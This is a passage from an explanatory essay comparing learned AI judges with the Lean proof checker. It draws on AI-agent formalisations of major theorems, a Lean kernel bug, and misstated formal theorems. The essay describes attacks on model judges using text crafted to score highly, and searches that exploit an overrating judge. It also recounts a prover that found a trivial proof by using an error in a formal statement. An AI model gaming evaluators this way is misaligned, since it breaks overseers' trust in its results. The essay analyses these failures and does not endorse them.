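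A developer can measure the real rate by having people check some of the answers that the judge approved. If the judge approves every correct answer, a random sample of 200 approved answers would contain about two mistakes with the first judge and ten or eleven with the second. This works as long as the people can recognise mistakes, which becomes harder as the tasks get harder. The problem also gets worse when a developer uses the judge to choose the best of many answers. Someone can also attack a model judge with text written to get a high score regardless of its merits.

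### A judge that no argument can persuade

In mathematics, developers can use a very different kind of evaluator, the proof checker in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its kernel, a small fixed program, accepts only proofs that follow from the axioms by the permitted rules. The kernel isn't trained on the proofs it checks, and explanations of why a step is plausible don't affect its decision.

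Human judges of proofs are slower and make mistakes. Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. After a prize was offered for a proof in 1908, people submitted 621 incorrect attempts in the first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

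In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated a version of the repaired proof into Lean in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved the 29,511 theorems that the final result uses. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof has no unproved steps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two external checkers also accepted it.

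The agents also judged each other's work. Before one of them started on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out an error in a claim that another was relying on, about the denominators of certain coefficients. The second agent recalculated, agreed, and dropped its planned proof. Copies of the same model can therefore find each other's mistakes, at least when they can redo the calculation.

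These reviews guided the search, but a proof counted only if Lean accepted it. If the reviewing agents had missed half of the false statements, the other agents would have wasted time trying to prove them, but Lean would still have accepted none of the proofs. The agents produced about six billion tokens. A search that long against a learned judge would probably have found many arguments that the judge scored too highly, whereas with a correct proof checker, more attempts only give the agents more chances to find a valid proof.

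However, the checker doesn't make the search succeed. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state, and they succeeded only after the team moved them to a platform that kept a map of which statements depended on which.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

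The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. Axiom listed 34 substantial differences as noteworthy, and the team had to resolve each one before the proof could go through. The theorem still held. Generations of expert readers had left these problems in the literature, perhaps partly because they had the same background knowledge as its authors and skipped the same steps. Lean checks every step, so it doesn't miss errors in this way.

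Proof checkers can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, a researcher published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. The developers received a report of the bug on 28 July and pushed a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They have promised more testing and more independently written checkers (Lean release notes, 2026). Independent checkers, like independent judges, are useful because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each of them.

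Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads another effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, checked Anthropic's proof for such a trick. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He then had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so results. They were harmless, and he considers it extremely unlikely that the agents used a hack to finish the proof.

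### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and forgot the word "positive". The statement would be false, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, so no search could find a proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required $n$ to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would be true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

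The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of one of Paul Erdős's problems because the formal version of the problem contained an error. Lean had correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement. A long search is dangerous here too, since a prover that looks for any proof of the statement as written will eventually find a loophole in it.

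People could rule this out fairly easily for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes one line and an automatic comparison confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. But many results involve newer and more complicated ideas, so someone has to check every definition the statement uses.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how hard independent evaluation can be. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had lacked a proof that its quantum version exists in the form physicists need. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found such a proof, and five physicists reviewed it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 3 November 2026) explains that the reviewers focused on whether the definitions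 and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones.

The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues later said that, for such a problem, a computer can check whether the proof is valid, so the hard question is whether it proves the theorem that was announced.

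This arrangement let the physicists accept a result without following all of its reasoning. The model had also written a 1,147-page explanation, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they did not claim to fully understand it. They still had to understand the statement of the result themselves and could not leave that to Lean.

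Even experts can disagree about what a correct theorem achieves. OpenAI described its result as part of a famous prize problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes existence proofs of this type unless they also establish further properties of the theory. He is criticizing the announcement and doesn't identify a faulty step in the proof. Settling the dispute requires reading the prize description and deciding what its writers intended.

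A household could give the pantry robot a small fixed checker too. The checker might approve an order only if the order puts something on every empty shelf and costs no more than £50. The robot couldn't get a £60 order approved by arguing for it. But the checker would approve four packets of salt, and it would approve two £30 orders on the same day if the household had forgotten to apply the limit to the daily total. It would also take prices and delivery dates from the robot's records, so it would approve an order from the late wholesaler if those records showed the flour arriving on time.
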